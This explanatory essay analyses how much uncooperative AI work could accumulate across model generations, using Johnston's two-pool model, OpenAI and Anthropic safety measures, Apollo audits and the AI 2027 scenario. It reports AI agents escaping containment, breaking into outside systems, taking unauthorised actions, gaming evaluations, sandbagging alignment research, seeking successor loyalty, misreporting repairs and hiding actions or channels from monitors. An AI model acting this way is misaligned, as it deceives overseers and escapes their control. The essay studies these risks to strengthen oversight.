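Much of the evidence OpenAI asks for would also help someone track the uncooperative share. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review their training data, monitor agents live and stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit allows. Graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that pleases them. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Later monitors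 could then examine the original records, although re-testing an old model would still require its weights and working environment.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* includes the requirement most relevant to self-propagation, which is that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, including data it generated and answers it graded, so that they can undo the effects. These records would also help show how much misbehaviour can spread. The principles would also let each of several senior managers veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

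In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants an attempt to count as an incident even if safeguards prevent it or the model abandons it. This matters for measuring trends, because if agents try to escape 20 times a month and better containment reduces successful escapes from ten to one, security has improved a great deal but the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. He also doubts that meeting all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

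The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the uncooperative share also depends on the work models do after training. OpenAI has since extended its checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

A series of acceptable safety cases can still add up to a bad trajectory. If models start out misbehaving in 5 percent of their work, and reviewers allow an increase of half a percentage point with each new model, the share reaches 10 percent after ten approvals. To prevent this, reviewers would need to compare each model with much older ones as well as with its immediate predecessor.

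Cancelling a model's release doesn't necessarily keep its faults out of later models. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. But thezvi quotes a report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further training and future generations. Returning to the base model might remove the faults if they arose only in the later reinforcement learning, but if the base model already had them, other models built from it could inherit them.

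### Who checks the evidence?

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of its claims. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

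- Training did not give models an incentive for it.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, since finding no subversion means little if detection is poor. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

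OpenAI's tests offer some support for watching trends. *How we measure alignment*, from December, describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is measuring. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated their misbehaviour. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore give the wrong rate of misbehaviour and still rank models correctly, which is enough to show whether successive models are improving.

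At the start of December, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This would make observability a condition for further progress, which fits Johnston's model well. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

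## Can a failing trajectory be brought back?

A company that sees misbehaviour rising can monitor more or fix what it finds faster. Johnston tried both in the two-pool model. With his central values, the uncooperative share settles at 25 percent in the long run, and about three times as much monitoring keeps it below 10 percent. Faster fixes alone can do the same, but the fix rate has to rise about sixfold.

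Even instant repair would leave the share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only the faults they have seen. Better monitoring has a lower floor. If developers saw everything and repaired it at today's rate, Johnston's equations would put the share at about 5 percent. The equations also show how the two kinds of effort combine once human labour is negligible:

| Change | Uncooperative share settles at |
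|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Twice the monitoring | 13% |
| Three times the monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Twice the fix rate | 15% |
| Six times the fix rate | 10% |
| Unlimited fix rate | 8% |
| Twice the monitoring and twice the fix rate | 8% |

Doubling both does as much as unlimited repair, so a company with a limited budget should probably spend on both.

Starting early also helps. Suppose a company triples its monitoring only after the share has reached 25 percent. With a five-month doubling time, the share would take about 15 months to fall to 15 percent and more than four years to reach 10, even if the new monitors worked at full strength immediately. Most of the uncooperative work at that stage is inherited, and each generation removes only part of it.

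### Should companies triple their safety spending?

EleutherAI suggests roughly a threefold increase in safety investment, with many caveats. The figure comes from the monitoring result, so it depends on the same guesses. The next table changes one central value at a time and gives the monitoring needed to hold the share at 10 percent, again by Johnston's equations:

| Changed value | Monitoring needed |
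|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times today's |
| Leakage 0.031 instead of 0.062 | No increase |
| Leakage 0.083 | 5.9 times |
| Self-propagation 0.85 instead of 1 | 1.8 times |
| Self-propagation 1.35 | 9.5 times |
| Evasion relative to monitoring 10 instead of 2 | 4.8 times |
| Fix rate 0.75 instead of 1.27 | 11.5 times |

Johnston treats the values in the table as possibilities, except for the low fix rate, which is what his method gives if AI labour doubles every three months. The right answer could therefore be no increase or more than a tenfold increase.

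Tripling the monitoring may also take more than three times the money. Elsewhere in his report, Johnston assumes that the output of safety research grows with the square root of spending. If monitoring scales the same way, tripling it would take nine times the budget.

EleutherAI also advises companies and governments to build the ability to change course quickly, and considers this advice more robust. It depends less on the exact parameters, since it helps as long as warnings usually arrive before the damage is permanent.

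### Agent-3 and Agent-4

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much more abrupt failure. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow the Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Like OpenBrain's staff, it fails because it can't reliably tell success from failure and won't give up enough performance for safety. The scenario describes Agent-3 itself as "only honest about things the training process can verify", a line EleutherAI quotes.

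Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on some alignment research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the Spec. It therefore meets both parts of Johnston's definition of uncooperative work. The scenario compares its concern for people's wishes to people's concern for insects' wishes.

Johnston reads Agent-3 as cooperating some of the time, though the story leaves unclear how often, and Agent-4 as almost wholly uncooperative. He estimates that Agent-4 does about seven times as much effective work as Agent-3, an increase of 2.8 doublings in four to six months. His usual leakage rate of 0.062 can't produce such a sudden loss of cooperation, so he raises it to 0.9 when Agent-4 appears. At that rate, nine tenths of the effort to build cooperative successors produces uncooperative ones.

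In other respects the story fits his equations well. Oversight weakens as AI takes over more of the work, because Agent-4 thinks in an internal language that Agent-3 can't read. But probes of Agent-4's internal activity still raise alarms when it thinks about deceiving the company. This resembles the temporary rise in observed misbehaviour that the equations predict after a sudden failure.

### Why the rescue needs a thirtyfold gain

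Suppose leakage is 0.9 and developers want to hold the uncooperative share at 10 percent. For each unit of AI labour, the cooperative nine tenths leak 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and existing uncooperative work adds 0.1, so 91 percent of new work is uncooperative before any corrections. To keep the share from rising, developers have to correct about 96 percent of it. In the central case, they correct 24 percent at the same share.

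Johnston finds that increasing both the fix rate and the productivity of monitoring 30-fold is almost enough. Developers would then see about 98 percent of misbehaviour and fix 97 percent of what they saw, which would keep the share just above 10 percent. Besides requiring extra effort, the corrections would destroy about 60 percent of all new production.

In the version of AI 2027 where people recover control, OpenBrain returns to an older design whose reasoning people can read. This cuts the speedup from AI research from 70-fold to 20-fold. The company also expands its human safety expertise fivefold and spends three months focused on safety, using about 65 percent of its computing power for that work.

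Johnston estimates that AI progress slows to about a tenth of the pace it has in the version without a recovery, which leaves ten times as much time for safety work per unit of growth. He also assumes that safety work gets ten times its previous computing power, which multiplies its output by 3.2 under the square-root rule. The total gain is about 32-fold, close to the 30-fold gain his equations require.

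The agreement, which he calls surprising, is weak evidence for either the scenario or the model. AI 2027 doesn't give the earlier share of computing power, so the tenfold increase is a guess. That guess would be about right if OpenBrain had started near the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026. If OpenBrain had started at 20 percent, the total gain would be only 18-fold.

Johnston warns that the results would differ sharply between leakage of 0.8 and 0.99. The difference appears milder in the equations, where the required gain is about 26-fold at 0.8 and 40-fold at 0.99. Whether leakage jumps at all matters far more, because the central value requires only three times the monitoring and no change in the fix rate.

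A breakthrough in alignment finally saves OpenBrain, but the two-pool model has no good equivalent for one. The nearest would be a fall in leakage to almost zero, and Johnston has no data from which to estimate how much effort that would take. He notes that returns on AI research have been smooth and predictable so far, so a forecaster might assume that a breakthrough takes as much effort as the same gain from ordinary safety work. The thirtyfold effort only has to hold off failure until the breakthrough, and doing that for a few months should be easier than doing it forever.

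For policy, a reliable upper limit on leakage would be more useful than a better estimate of almost any other quantity in the model. A government that prepared for leakage of 0.06 would be helpless if the true figure were 0.9, while one that prepared for 0.9 could needlessly give up most of the benefits of AI.

### Researchers that repair known faults

AI systems could do much of the extra safety work themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude worked as an automated researcher on ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Claude proposed changes to another model's training and revised them based on the results. It found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the model less capable.

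For deception, Claude's best method closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for methods from human researchers. Claude's methods also improved scores on tests Claude had not seen during the research and on the auditing tool Petri, and they worked on models more than four times larger.

This is strong evidence that AI can speed up repair, at least for faults that someone has already named and can measure. Each failure came with a benchmark, so the researchers didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. In Johnston's terms, the experiment raises the fix rate but doesn't change observability, and a higher fix rate alone can't bring the share below 8 percent.

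The same year, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now work on the fault only because the incident revealed it.

An earlier experiment shows why developers also have to check the AI agents doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude agents beat people at getting weak models to supervise strong ones. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), the agents also tried to game their evaluation in four ways. People caught these attempts, but a company running thousands of such projects will probably miss some.

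Using teams of agents may make this worse. Anthropic has found that groups of AI agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A company that wants faster safety research has a reason to use teams.

### What the pauses of 2026 changed

In the two-pool model, speed alone makes no difference, so a pause helps only if safety work continues while AI labour stops growing. If AI labour grew half as fast while monitoring, repair and evasion continued at their current monthly rates, the uncooperative share would settle at about 9 percent instead of 25 percent.

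Companies tried pauses several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research environments where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to more secure systems before other work.

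Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning at the end of August, after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

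A short pause has little effect by itself. Suppose AI growth stops for two weeks while monitoring continues as usual. In Johnston's equations, observability rises from 50 to about 51.5 percent, and nearly two thirds of that gain disappears over the next seven months of growth. The lasting benefit has to come from changes the company makes before restarting growth.

OpenAI did make lasting changes. In its new monitoring system, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring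 uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Despite these measures, a model escaped its closed training environment through a configuration error on September 20, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's account of its response. OpenAI had already replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. During the pause, it set teams of its best hacking models to attack its barriers. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a hidden channel through which agents could communicate. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on October 1.

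OpenAI closed many holes in eleven days, but outsiders couldn't confirm that the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

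Training a model offline also solves only part of the problem. It protects other people's computers, but the model can still learn to exploit a loose grading script and pass the habit on to its successors. Containment limits the damage from misbehaviour, but the uncooperative share depends on how much of that misbehaviour later systems inherit.

Pauses are also expensive. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month, mainly to protect its models and trade secrets from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned investors such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless expects to have to pause again.

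By December, Anthropic was trying to make pauses routine. In InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes delaying the company's next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic has moved more than 100 specialists to security work and introduced a 14-day cooling-off period after a model finishes training, during which nobody may use that model to speed up further development. Amodei wants US law to require independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations.

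Regular pauses of that length could make a large difference. They would stretch a six-month release cycle to eight or nine months. If AI labour stopped growing during each pause while safety work continued, Johnston's equations would give a long-run share of about 13 to 16 percent. That is still above his threshold, and the estimate assumes that companies don't make up the lost time by taking bigger steps between generations.

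### Building with older models

Companies could also follow Johnston's suggestion and build new AI with older, better-understood models, while still selling the newest ones to customers. Anthropic's fourteen-day cooling-off period is a very mild version of this. It may be long enough to run a standard set of tests, but not to invent the tests that Anthropic's earlier audits lacked.

Staying one generation behind slows a company more when AI does more of its work. Suppose each generation does 2.3 times as much effective work as the one before, which is how much AI labour grows in six months at today's estimated pace. A company one generation behind would lose about 28 percent of its speed of progress if AI labour equalled human labour, and about half if AI labour were ten times human labour. These figures are probably too high, since some of the growth in AI labour comes from more chips instead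 of better models.

Older models also don't necessarily behave better. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-5.1 for deception far more often than GPT-5.2. A company that stayed with the older model would know more about its faults but might have more of them to correct. Staying is worthwhile when the newer model's record might look good only because monitoring was weak, as may be the case with GPT-6 Astra.

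### If the safety workers are uncooperative

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending it against other models. In Johnston's equations, an uncooperative system assigned to safety work adds nothing to monitoring. A real system could do more harm by reporting a repair it never made. The company would then believe its fix rate had risen, while the fault passed to the next generation.

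A model that is uncooperative in only a small share of its work could still be deceptive, because it could work honestly except when a study might lead people to retire it. Planted faults would reveal this deception only if some of them might also lead people to retire the model.

Some results are still hard to fake. When a red-team agent finds a way out of a virtual machine, engineers can confirm it by repeating the escape, whether or not the agent wanted to help. Its failure to find a way out is much weaker evidence, because the agent may not have tried. OpenAI's agents found no easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from monitors, but that reassuring finding depends on how honestly they searched. Similarly, in automated alignment research, people can confirm that a new training method improves a score, but not that the AI looked for faults that the score doesn't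 measure.

Slowing development also helps less as the uncooperative share grows, because it allows as much extra time for evasion as for monitoring. In Johnston's equations, if the uncooperative share is one half, even an unlimited slowdown would raise observability only from 20 to 33 percent. If the share is nine tenths, observability would reach at most about 5 percent.

As long as people still control the computers, they can still switch a system off, disconnect it from the network or return to an older model without its cooperation. They would then have to rebuild oversight themselves, with help from models they have good reason to trust. This is possible only if they have kept such models and enough staff who can do the work without the newer ones.
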